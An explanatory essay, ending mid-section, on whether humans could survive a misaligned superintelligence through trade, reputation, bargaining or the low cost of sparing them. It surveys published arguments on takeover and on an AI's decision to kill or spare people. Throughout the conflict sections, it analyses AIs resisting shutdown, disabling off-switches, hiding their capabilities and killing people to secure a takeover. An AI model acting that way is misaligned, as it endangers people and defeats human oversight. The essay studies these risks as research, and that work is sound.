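# Whether humans could survive a misaligned superintelligence through trade, signalling or the low cost of sparing them

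## The question and the terms it needs

Most AI safety research concerns how to avoid building an AI that is far more capable than humans and has goals its developers didn't intend, or how to keep such an AI under control. A smaller literature covers what would happen to humans if those efforts failed. The AI might kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of its other projects. It might also leave people alive because it could profit from trading with them, wants other powerful agents to trust it, accepts payment from someone who wants humans spared, or cares about humans a little itself. If any of these reasons is strong enough, human survival requires much less than a near-perfect match between the AI's goals and human goals.

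Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued the pessimistic side in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He considers an AI that is indifferent to humans. Such an AI could burn the biosphere for energy to think and build faster, so that its probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. The sun holds far more energy, but this gives the AI no reason to spare the biosphere, because it can take both, and the Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the sun to collect its light. Soares also argues that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks the AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to guard against a rival forever. Humans do keep some animals, but he points out that the number of horses collapsed when the car arrived, and that the remaining ones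 are there because some people like horses.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that Soares ought to put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival outweighs the resource motive, so the argument should be about whether the AI has such a preference. He noted that people spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

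Both sides agree on much of this. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, agrees that an AI would spare us if it cared about us even very slightly. But he and Soares think that getting an AI to care slightly is about as hard as getting it to care fully. Soares also told Christiano that his own essay covered only an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, answered that this left out other reasons such an AI might spare humans. It could have uses for them in trade or science, and it may be unsure how other powerful beings would react to their deaths.

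### Terms

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended, so it acts against human interests when it can. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. An AI can be either without being the other, and the difference matters because a misaligned AI of moderate ability may still need human workers or be deterred by human armies.

Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power other than through agreements they keep. It need not involve any deaths. This definition follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It excludes cases where AIs buy their position from humans and honour the deals. It also excludes cases where a human group seizes power with obedient AIs, because Greenblatt counts an AI as misaligned only if no such group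 controls it.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's own goals favour what humans want. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this into a number. In his model humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, humans receive a share $x$, and the AI's payoff is

$$u_A(x) = (1-\alpha)\,G(x) + \alpha\,u_H(x),$$

where $G$ is how much the AI achieves of its own separate goal, $u_H$ is the human payoff, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is alignment. At $\alpha = 0$ the AI hands resources to humans only to pay for what they supply. At $\alpha = 1$ it wants nothing except what is good for them. The values in between depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs, so a figure such as 0.9 means little by itself.

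Care is the weight an AI's own goals give to humans' survival or wishes, apart from anything it gains in return. In Mohseni's model, care and alignment are the same number because the model contains only one human payoff to care about. Outside the model they can differ, since an AI might put great weight on humans staying alive and none on what they would like to do with their lives. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes this objection to treating alignment as a single scale. It imagines a superintelligence that has every human value except the love of novelty, and so gives people the best possible day and then repeats that day for ever.

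Some writers use "aligned" to describe an AI's behaviour rather than its goals. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, call an AI system aligned if it provides a service to humans in a way that reduces its own replication, whatever its motives. An AI threatened with deletion might behave that way without caring about humans.

Leverage is what humans can withhold from an AI, or inflict on it, if the two reach no agreement. Mohseni derives the first kind from the AI's independence, the share of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. An AI with an independence of 0.7 would lose 30 per cent of its output if humans stopped working with it, and if it doesn't care about humans, it will give up at most 30 per cent of the resources to prevent that. The second kind is the power to do damage. Both lower the AI's disagreement point, which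 in bargaining theory is what a side gets if bargaining fails. Leverage disappears when humans become weak enough, but the AI could still care about them.

### Why an AI would want what humans have

Soares's argument depends on the AI having a use for more energy and matter than it already has. The usual support for this assumption is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom stated in its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom claims that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

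An AI whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi can compute more of them with more computers, which take matter and energy to build and run. Even a goal that looks modest can lead an AI to seek more resources. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could make and count them, then go on using resources to check the count if it had no better use for those resources. An AI that cares about a single planet could use the matter of other planets to defend it. Bostrom observes that humans are certainly physical resources and might also be threats.

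He also wrote that a superintelligence that cannot rule out other powerful agents faces strategic considerations nobody yet fully understands, and that these might change what it has reason to do. This qualification is the starting point for the arguments that reputation or payment from outside could give a superintelligence reason to spare humans.

How much the thesis can predict is in dispute. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests it formally. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a finite set of outcomes, and represents ignorance of its goals by ranking those outcomes at random, with none favoured in advance. A goal is convergent if an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to pursue it. Power is convergent under several definitions of power. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent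 goal ranks every pair of options. If each of two courses of action opens up outcomes that the other doesn't, the agent's preference between them can depend on its goals, and the thesis then predicts nothing. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, intuitively because an agent that can bring about any outcome can do well by whatever goal it has.

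*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It concludes that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AIs would seek power and disempower humanity. That is an objection to expecting a takeover, but the question of what happens to humans afterwards assumes that one has occurred. This question needs only a weaker version of the thesis, that extra matter and energy would help with most goals, so an AI in charge would have some reason to take what humans live on. The weaker version doesn't specify how strong that reason is.

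Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so an AI intelligent enough to take over would not necessarily be wise enough to be kind. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational being that understood them. But an AI could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts or be moved by them.

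*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence comes with values built in, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish. It concludes that a paperclip maximiser that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic. Even if that is right, an evolved organism's values primarily concern its own needs, so an AI could have a rich set of values centred on its own flourishing without valuing humans.

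The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a given AI is to be indifferent to humans. Bostrom names other ways to predict an AI's goals, such as looking at what competent designers intended or, if the AI was made by copying a human brain, at the goals it inherited from that person. Christiano's view is fully compatible with the thesis. He claims that real AIs acquire their preferences through a messy process, which could easily produce some slight regard for humans.

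### Weighing the reasons to spare humans

The various arguments fit into one comparison. An AI with the power to decide spares humans if

$$C + T + R + P > F + D.$$

The left-hand side contains the AI's care for humans ($C$), its gains from trading with them ($T$), the value of the reputation it earns by sparing them ($R$) and payments from others who want them spared ($P$). The right-hand side contains the resources it forgoes by sparing them ($F$) and the danger of leaving them alive ($D$). Each term measures how much the item matters to the AI's own goals. The AI Soares describes is indifferent to humans, so $C = 0$, and his argument also requires the sum of $T$, $R$ and $P$ to be less than the right-hand side. Christiano replies that $F$ is tiny, and that $D$ is also tiny for a very powerful AI.

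This comparison is a way to sort arguments, and nobody has derived it as a result. Greenblatt similarly weighs an AI's motives for keeping humans alive against what it would lose by doing so, but he applies this mainly to deaths that are a by-product of the AI's industrial expansion. He thinks an extremely small motive could be enough to prevent those deaths. He doubts it would be enough if killing large numbers of people made the takeover more likely to succeed, which in the comparison is a large $D$ at an early date. An AI might also want humans dead, or want to alter them beyond recognition, in which case $C$ is negative.

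The terms are also not independent, and leverage is the clearest example. If humans can damage an AI, it has a reason to bargain with them, but also a reason to get rid of them first. Leverage can therefore raise both $T$ and $D$, and which effect is larger depends on whether each side can trust the other to keep a bargain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that whether a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence would trade with humans or steal from them depends on the incentives it faces.

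The decision may also fall to several competing AIs rather than one. Each could conclude that sparing humans would set it too far back against its rivals, even though the resources required would be tiny compared with what the AIs hold together. An agent can also have sufficient reason to do something and still not do it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never act on their very smallest priorities, however little effort they require, and he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would be the same.

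### Three outcomes

"Survival" covers a lot of ground, and three outcomes need separating.

The first term is extinction, which Greenblatt defines strictly to mean that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He counts it as death if an AI changes people against their will into something drastically different, but not if they agree to have their minds copied into computers. Soares would not count it as survival if the AI replaced us with some improved facsimile.

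The second outcome is disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer control their own future. This includes a world where billions died during the takeover and the survivors live in shelters, and one where nearly everybody lives comfortably on an Earth that the AI has chosen to leave alone. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a "terrarium".

The third is a future close to the best that humans could have, which near-optimal alignment would produce by definition. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses one premise to say that AIs permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, and a separate premise to say that this is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. None of his premises mentions extinction. He is concerned about humans losing power to systems that have escaped their control, and does not assume that humans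 should always keep it.

A mechanism can therefore reduce how aligned an AI must be for humans to survive without making the third outcome more likely. Suppose aliens pay an AI to keep humans alive. The AI has a reason to use as few resources as possible, so it might keep them in a shelter on a planet whose oceans it has boiled away. Suppose instead that the AI cares just enough to leave humans a billionth of the resources within its reach. That could be ample for everyone alive today, but the AI would still use the rest for its own purposes.

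How much this matters depends on what one values. Soares told Christiano that he had not thought much about whether humans might get a small future on a spare asteroid, because it matters little compared with the fate of the rest of the universe. Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die should have good grounds for saying so.

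In formal work, Mohseni asks what would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. That standard requires more than survival but may fall far short of the best available future. Alignment too weak to meet it might still keep people alive.

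## What keeping humans alive would cost

Christiano didn't show how he arrived at his range of a billionth to a trillionth of an AI's resources for keeping humans alive, but the main items are easy to estimate roughly. The fraction depends heavily on which resources are counted as the AI's. Earth holds nearly all the resources available to an AI that has just taken over, but only a modest share of the solar system's, and almost nothing compared with the galaxies the AI might eventually reach.

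### Sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with orbiting solar collectors, a Dyson swarm. To keep Earth from freezing, it would have to let some of the light through. By the time sunlight reaches us it has spread over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, $d \approx 1.5\times10^{11}$ metres. Earth intercepts a disc of radius $R \approx 6.4\times10^{6}$ metres. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

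$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, uses the same figure to argue against the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. He compares asking a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, for $77, and he expects Arnault to say no. A gap in the swarm would leave the AI with slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it would need a reason to leave one.

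The 77 dollars covers only the light that lands on Earth, but a real gap in the swarm would let more light escape. Because Earth moves, a swarm whose collectors can't move aside must leave a full ring open in the plane of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, that ring would take up a fraction $R/d$ of the sphere, about 4 in 100,000, and Arnault's bill would rise to about 7 million dollars.

But the Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from every part of its face. For collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the ring would need to be about 850,000 kilometres wide to avoid shading Earth at all. That is about 0.7 per cent of the sphere, which raises the cost to over a billion dollars. The figure of 4 in 100,000 holds only for collectors just inside Earth's orbit.

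A competent AI could avoid most of this loss. It could turn collectors edge-on as they pass in front of Earth, or put more collectors beyond Earth's orbit to catch the light that passed through the ring and missed Earth. The loss would then fall back towards 4.5 parts in ten billion, plus the resources needed for the extra equipment.

### The energy and matter on Earth

Soares begins his case in *But why would the AI kill us?* with the energy stored in living things. He recalls, while warning that he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Over the whole surface, that would equal ten days of Earth's sunlight, which is surely too high because much of the planet is open ocean or desert. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that sunlight at $2\times10^{17}$ watts and present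 human power use at about 12 trillion watts. On Soares's figure, the biosphere could supply humanity at its present rate for over 400 years. An AI that still ran on power stations might well want that energy, but one with a complete Dyson swarm would collect the same amount from the Sun in less than half a millisecond.

Soares is right that an AI can take the biosphere's energy as well as energy from elsewhere. An indifferent AI would burn the biosphere as long as that yielded more energy than the AI used to get it. But this shows only that sparing the biosphere would mean giving up some energy, and the amount can still be tiny.

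Even this assumes that the AI always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky argues that an AI whose goals have a hundred parts will probably have at least one that it can always serve a little better with more energy, and that one is enough to make it want more. A commenter on his essay offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a counterexample. Late in a game it has already won, AlphaGo often makes weak moves that lose points, apparently because its training rewarded winning regardless of the margin. An AI with that sort of goal might give up nothing it valued by leaving Earth alone, once it was certain of success. Go programs trained to maximise the margin reportedly don't give away points like this.

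Sparing humans would also mean giving up matter. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, so nearly all the matter the AI would give up is in the planet itself. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets combined, so an AI that wanted rock and metal would lose a much larger share of the solar system's supply by sparing Earth than it would lose of the sunlight. Taking the planet apart against its own gravity would need about $2.5\times10^{32}$ joules, roughly a week of the Sun's entire output. Asteroids and other smaller bodies are easier to take apart, so the AI would probably start there, but the energy needed wouldn't prevent it from dismantling Earth too.

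Half the local rock is very little to an AI that plans to expand beyond the solar system. Ord estimates that the part of the universe we could still affect contains between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. For an AI with ambitions on that scale, giving up nearby material matters mainly if it delays the AI's departure.

### Delay

Galaxies outside our own small group are moving away from us as space expands, and the expansion is speeding up. Beyond a certain distance, nothing that leaves today will ever arrive, even at the speed of light. Ord puts this distance at 16.5 billion light years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is

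$$\frac{3 \times 1}{16.5\times10^{9}} \approx 1.8\times10^{-10}.$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies, for each year of delay. The proportion is nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light or faster. At his rate, the losses from other delays are as follows.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 2 trillion |
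| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |

Sparing humans could delay an AI because fast industrial growth would wreck their habitat. Christiano thinks this is a more plausible cause of human deaths than a Dyson swarm. If industry on Earth used power equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts, about 170 times what humans use now, its waste heat alone would warm the planet almost as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would. At 10 per cent, much of the planet would be too hot to live on. An AI that wanted people to survive outdoors would have to stop expanding industry on Earth somewhere below that level and continue growing in space, where it would have less to build with at first.

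Christiano guesses that keeping humans alive would delay a misaligned superintelligence by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt says the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and he estimates that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually have. Neither derives the figure of a month, and I doubt anyone could, because the delay depends on how fast an AI economy can grow and how soon it can move off the planet.

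A month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion of the available resources, so even a delay sixty times longer than Greenblatt expects would lose only a billionth. Christiano's range, from a trillionth to a billionth, corresponds to delays of between about two days and five years. He adds that people who share MIRI's expectation of fast AI progress should expect a delay of hours or days, which would reduce the loss further.

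The lost sunlight can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose the AI needs ten years of a full swarm's output to build and launch its probes. Losing 4.5 parts in ten billion of that output to keep Earth lit would delay it by about a seventh of a second. If it leaves the wide ring open and doesn't capture the wasted light, the delay grows to 27 days, so careless engineering alone could use up nearly all of Greenblatt's month.

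Even a tiny share of the reachable universe contains an enormous number of stars, and an AI could care about humans without caring enough to give up that many. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. The commenter expects this AI to slow its expansion to keep people alive. It would lose as much value by killing eight billion people as by losing 8 million stars. But at Ord's lower count of stars, the reachable universe shrinks by nearly 5,000 stars a second, so this AI would wait at most about half an hour. A month's delay would lose it at least 12 billion stars. To accept that delay, an AI that weighs lives against stars one by one would need to value each life at more than one star. An AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for humans would accept it if that share were only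 a sixty-billionth.

Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves a civilisation's chance of reaching the launch date by even one part in 5 billion. An AI might therefore choose some of the delay for its own reasons, and it could keep Earth habitable during that time without losing any more galaxies.

All these figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating much as it does now. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that the limit on what we can reach exists only under accelerating expansion, and its value for the limit agrees with Ord's. If the acceleration faded, no galaxy would slip permanently out of reach and we would lose less by waiting. If instead the energy driving the expansion grew denser with time, Ord explains, the universe would tear itself apart at a fixed date and we would lose more by waiting, though a month would still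 be a tiny part of the time available.

### Earth, shelters or uploads

The resources discussed so far would keep Earth habitable. Greenblatt distinguishes this from two ways to keep people alive that would take fewer resources. An AI could put them in shelters and destroy the biosphere outside, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers as uploads.

Keeping humans alive in a shelter would take a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 billion watts would keep everyone's body going. That is two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Growing food takes much more energy than the food contains, but even all the power that humans use today is only three parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

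The harder part is building somewhere for 8 billion people to live before the outside becomes deadly. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that air and food are free or cheap now because Earth supplies them. In an economy that is dismantling Earth, they would become expensive manufactured goods, and an AI willing to spend only one dollar on a person's survival would let that person die. Greenblatt ranks shelters as cheaper than preserving Earth but gives no separate figure. An AI could also spend less by sheltering only a few thousand people, which would avoid extinction but let everyone else die.

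Greenblatt suggests that keeping humans alive as uploads would take a trillionth of the AI's resources, or possibly less. At Ord's rate, that is equivalent to about two days of delay. That seems possible if the AI can scan people quickly, since it could then store the scans while it expanded and run them later. But nobody can yet copy a human mind into a computer, so the figure is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist. Uploading also counts as survival only if the person consents, so anyone who refused would need a shelter or a habitable Earth.

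### When the price is no longer small

The calculation in galaxies applies to an AI that cares as much about the far future as about next week, and many AIs might not. An AI with a monthly discount factor $\delta$ values an outcome one month later at $\delta$ times the same outcome now. If sparing humans delays everything it wants by a month, it loses a share $1-\delta$ of the total value. An AI that discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, as a human investor might, would lose about 0.4 per cent, some 250 million times the loss in galaxies.

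Greenblatt says that tiny amounts of motivation to spare humans may no longer protect them if the AI is so impatient that a month's delay reduces the value it expects by much more than one part in a million. At exactly one part in a million, the AI would halve the value it places on a payoff for every 58,000 years it has to wait. That is very patient by human standards, but reaching half of the available galaxies would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light, so the AI would count nearly all of them as worthless. It would care mainly about what it could do in the next few hundred thousand years, and a month is a much larger part of that period than of 30 billion years. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs have less to gain from a takeover that takes time and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans instead.

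A patient AI can also have a strong reason to avoid delay if it is racing a rival or still fighting humans who could hurt it, because a few days might then decide who wins.

An AI might also want Earth in particular, as in Christiano's example of one that cares about turning the planet into a giant data centre. To leave Earth alone, such an AI would have to give up most of what it wants, however many galaxies it could reach. But it could still move people to shelters elsewhere or upload them, using very few of its resources.

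## Conflict between humans and AI, and agreements that might prevent it

An AI that has securely taken over would give up very little by leaving humans alive. Before that point, it also has to consider the danger that living humans could stop it. This danger, $D$ in the comparison of reasons to spare humans, can matter far more to the AI during a takeover than the sunlight or galaxies it would lose by sparing them.

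### Killing for safety

Suppose an AI expects a takeover to succeed with probability 0.90, and could raise that to 0.95 by releasing a pathogen that kills most people. The extra 0.05 is worth a twentieth of everything the AI hopes to gain. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources. In this example, the AI therefore has at least 50 million times as much reason to kill people to secure the takeover as it has to kill them to save resources. An AI that cared about humans just enough to give up the resources needed to keep them alive would still release the pathogen.

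Christiano, in his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, agrees that a weak AI might kill most humans because that was the easiest way to win, because it had threatened mass killing to make governments back down and then carried out the threat, or because it had no other way to be sure that people were harmless. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would deliberately try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Bostrom had, however, mentioned in 2012 that humans might be threats.

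A weak AI may need people to run its power stations and chip factories, which gives it a reason not to kill everyone until robots can do that work.

Soares's argument that humans could build a rival superintelligence applies even after the AI has won. The AI could watch everyone to stop them from building one, but he expects clever people to try to evade the monitoring.

Shulman replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human while using little energy compared with a human body. The guards could also run the humans' habitat and its machinery, and they would be copies of systems that the AI's society used everywhere else. His argument holds even if the guards are much less efficient than he supposes. Ten guards for each of eight billion people, each running on 1,000 watts, would need 80 trillion watts. That is about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output,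 but several times as much power as humanity uses today, so an AI that still relied on power stations on Earth couldn't supply that much.

Soares and Shulman are therefore right about different levels of AI power. The motive to kill is strongest when an AI no longer needs human workers but still faces armies that could hurt it, or secret projects that it couldn't reliably find. It is weaker for an AI that controls the industry of a solar system. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. At that level, the danger is no larger than the top of his already tiny range for what an AI would gain by killing humans.

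If the AI is indifferent to humans, Soares is still right, since killing people once takes fewer resources than guarding them forever. Shulman's reply matters if the AI has any reason to keep them alive. The AI might also not need to guard people closely, because nobody can build a superintelligence without advanced chips. It could take the chips and the factories that make them and leave the people alive.

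### What each side would accept instead of war

An AI in the dangerous middle period has a reason to fight, but it would also lose something by fighting. Political scientists commonly analyse such conflicts with the bargaining theory of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995 and Robert Powell developed in 2006. In this theory, war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if they can agree on roughly how the war would end, they can both do better by dividing things that way without fighting.

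Call everything in dispute the stake, and give it a value of 1. The AI would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting would cost it a share $c_A$ of the stake. It expects $p - c_A$ from war, so it will accept any deal that leaves humans no more than

$$1 - p + c_A.$$

If an AI has a 0.9 chance of winning a war against humans but would lose 0.05 by fighting, it expects 0.85 from war and would accept a deal that leaves humans up to 0.15. If humans would also lose 0.05 by fighting, they expect only 0.05 from war. Both sides would then prefer any deal that gives humans between 0.05 and 0.15. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the theory to AI with a slightly different formula, in which war destroys a fixed fraction of whatever the winner gets. With the same numbers, the AI would accept a deal that leaves humans up to 0.145.

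The human share shrinks quickly as the AI gets stronger. At a winning probability of 0.999 and a cost of 0.0001, the AI would leave humans a share of at most 0.0011. An AI that bargains well could leave them even less, only what they could expect to get by fighting.

Whether a 0.0011 share would keep everyone alive depends on what the stake is. If it is Earth's land, humans would get about 164,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Tunisia. Eight billion people would be more crowded there than in Manila, with no room for farms. But if the stake is everything the AI could ever reach, 0.0011 is more than a million times what Greenblatt thinks sparing humans would take. A patient AI should care about the larger stake, because losing the war would also mean losing the galaxies. Even a one-in-a-million chance of defeat would then be reason enough to make a deal that spares humans, provided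 the deal removed the danger.

### Why the deals fail

The theory has two main explanations for why wars happen anyway. The two sides may disagree about who would win, or they may be able to agree on terms but not trust each other to keep them.

Suppose the AI correctly believes that it would win with probability 0.9, but humans put its chance at 0.6. If each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, humans expect 0.35 from fighting and the AI will offer at most 0.15, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever the two estimates differ by more than the combined losses from fighting.

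The AI could try to correct the humans' estimate of its strength, but they would know that it had a reason to bluff. If it proved its strength by revealing how it would attack, they could prepare a defence. It might also have a reason to look weak. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI may gain by hiding its abilities, whether or not it is aligned.

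Goldstein argues that disagreement of this kind is unusually likely between humans and AIs. Scores on multiple-choice tests are poor evidence of who would win a war. The two sides have never fought before, and they might fight over control of data and networks, for which there are few precedents. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on machines. Nobody can read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and it can behave differently in situations unlike those its developers tested.

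Most of these are reasons the outcome would be hard to predict. Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, since two equally uncertain sides could still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds that humans and AIs may reason very differently from the same evidence, and that many humans will be overconfident. Leaders who think of AIs as obedient tools may be certain they would win and see no need to negotiate.

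### The commitment problem

Now suppose both sides know that the AI would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.999 next year. Each year's resources are worth 1, and the winner of a war this year keeps both years' resources. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting this year, whether or not it won.

If war starts now, humans can expect $0.7 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.3$ and the AI can expect $0.3 \times 2 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Both would prefer a peace in which humans get everything this year and 0.4 next year, for a total of 1.4, and the AI gets the remaining 0.6. But next year the AI will be able to take nearly everything, and will have no reason to leave humans more than about 0.0011. Even if the AI hands over everything it has this year, humans can count on only 1.0011 from peace, which is less than the 1.3 they expect from war. So humans attack, or the AI expects the attack and attacks first.

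This is the commitment problem, and it is more severe than in the example. If the future lasts millions of years instead of one, nothing the AI could hand over this year would make up for what humans expect to lose later. Mohseni finds the same problem where humans can stop AI development without a war. Humans stop development if they expect to be worse off under the later terms, even when a binding promise from the AI would have made both sides better off.

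Human states have faced milder versions of this. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future shift in power. He expects shifts between humans and AIs to be much larger and faster. AIs improve as companies train them with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and may come to improve themselves. The abruptness matters because rational rivals may still be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually, as Fearon argued in a later paper. A gradual shift could still go badly for humans, who would have reason to accept slightly worse terms each time and might never reach a point where fighting made sense.

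Some deals would shift the balance of power between humans and an AI. Goldstein compares disputes over an AI's off-switch to the dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. An AI that agrees to keep an off-switch becomes weaker, so humans can then demand more from it, while letting it improve itself even a little has the opposite effect. Making a smaller concession doesn't solve the problem, because it still shifts power in the same direction.

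If war starts, commitment problems also affect how many people die. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both limited war and total war are self-reinforcing.

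Human armies often coordinate on limits that both sides can recognise, such as a river, a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These limits work partly because each side has something similar to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect in return for sparing ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating matching targets, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by announcing in advance which computing cluster humans would destroy for each human city lost. He also proposes a cap on the growth of AI capabilities, which would deal with the shift in power directly.

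His analysis covers AIs with roughly human levels of power. He says that strategic models of conflict don't apply to AIs that are far stronger, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. In the bargaining formula, $p$ is then almost 1 and $c_A$ is almost 0, so the AI has almost nothing to gain from a deal.

### A model of when an AI would fight

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models when an AI would do better by seizing control, without considering bargaining. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period it operates. While humans control it, they shut it down with probability $s$ in each period. The AI can confront them, taking a one-time loss of $C$ but permanently removing the risk of shutdown. Confrontation may mean only disabling the off-switch, so the model doesn't show whether anyone dies.

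With a discount factor $\delta$ per period, the AI gains by confronting humans if $C$ is below

$$C^* = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} - \frac{1}{1-\delta(1-s)}.$$

The first term is the value of operating safely from the next period onwards, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. At $\delta = 0.99$ and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, these are 99 and 50.25, so the AI would give up as much as 48.75 periods' worth of reward to end human control. An AI with $\delta = 0.9$ that faces a 10 per cent risk would give up only about 3.7. At $\delta = 0.5$ and a 50 per cent risk, it wouldn't confront humans even if it had to give up nothing to do so.

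Saklakov then gives humans a choice between trusting the AI and trying to shut it down first. He concludes that peace can be stable only if fighting would leave the AI worse off. If the AI would gain or break even, humans who understand its incentives will not trust it, and conflict follows.

The model has one AI and one united human authority, each knowing what the other wants. It also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which greatly affects the result. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the AI in the first example would need slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of success before it would fight, even if the fighting itself used up or destroyed nothing. So an AI that doubted its chances would stay peaceful even if it didn't care about humans at all.

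Saklakov emphasises alignment as the way to make fighting unattractive to AIs, but under his formula, humans could also do this by shutting AIs down less often. If an AI would lose ten periods of reward by confronting humans and $\delta$ is 0.99, it prefers peace once the risk of shutdown falls below about 1 in 800 per period. If humans never shut it down, it has nothing to gain from confronting them. But the AI would have to believe that this restraint would last.

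### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans can't credibly promise to leave AIs running. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and a company will want to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist. This puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

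Threatening AIs with punishment adds little deterrence, because they already expect humans to turn them off. A legal right not to be shut down fails because it benefits the AI at human expense, which gives humans a reason to withdraw it later. A peace treaty is no more promising, because if one side destroyed the other, the destroyed side could not sue to enforce it.

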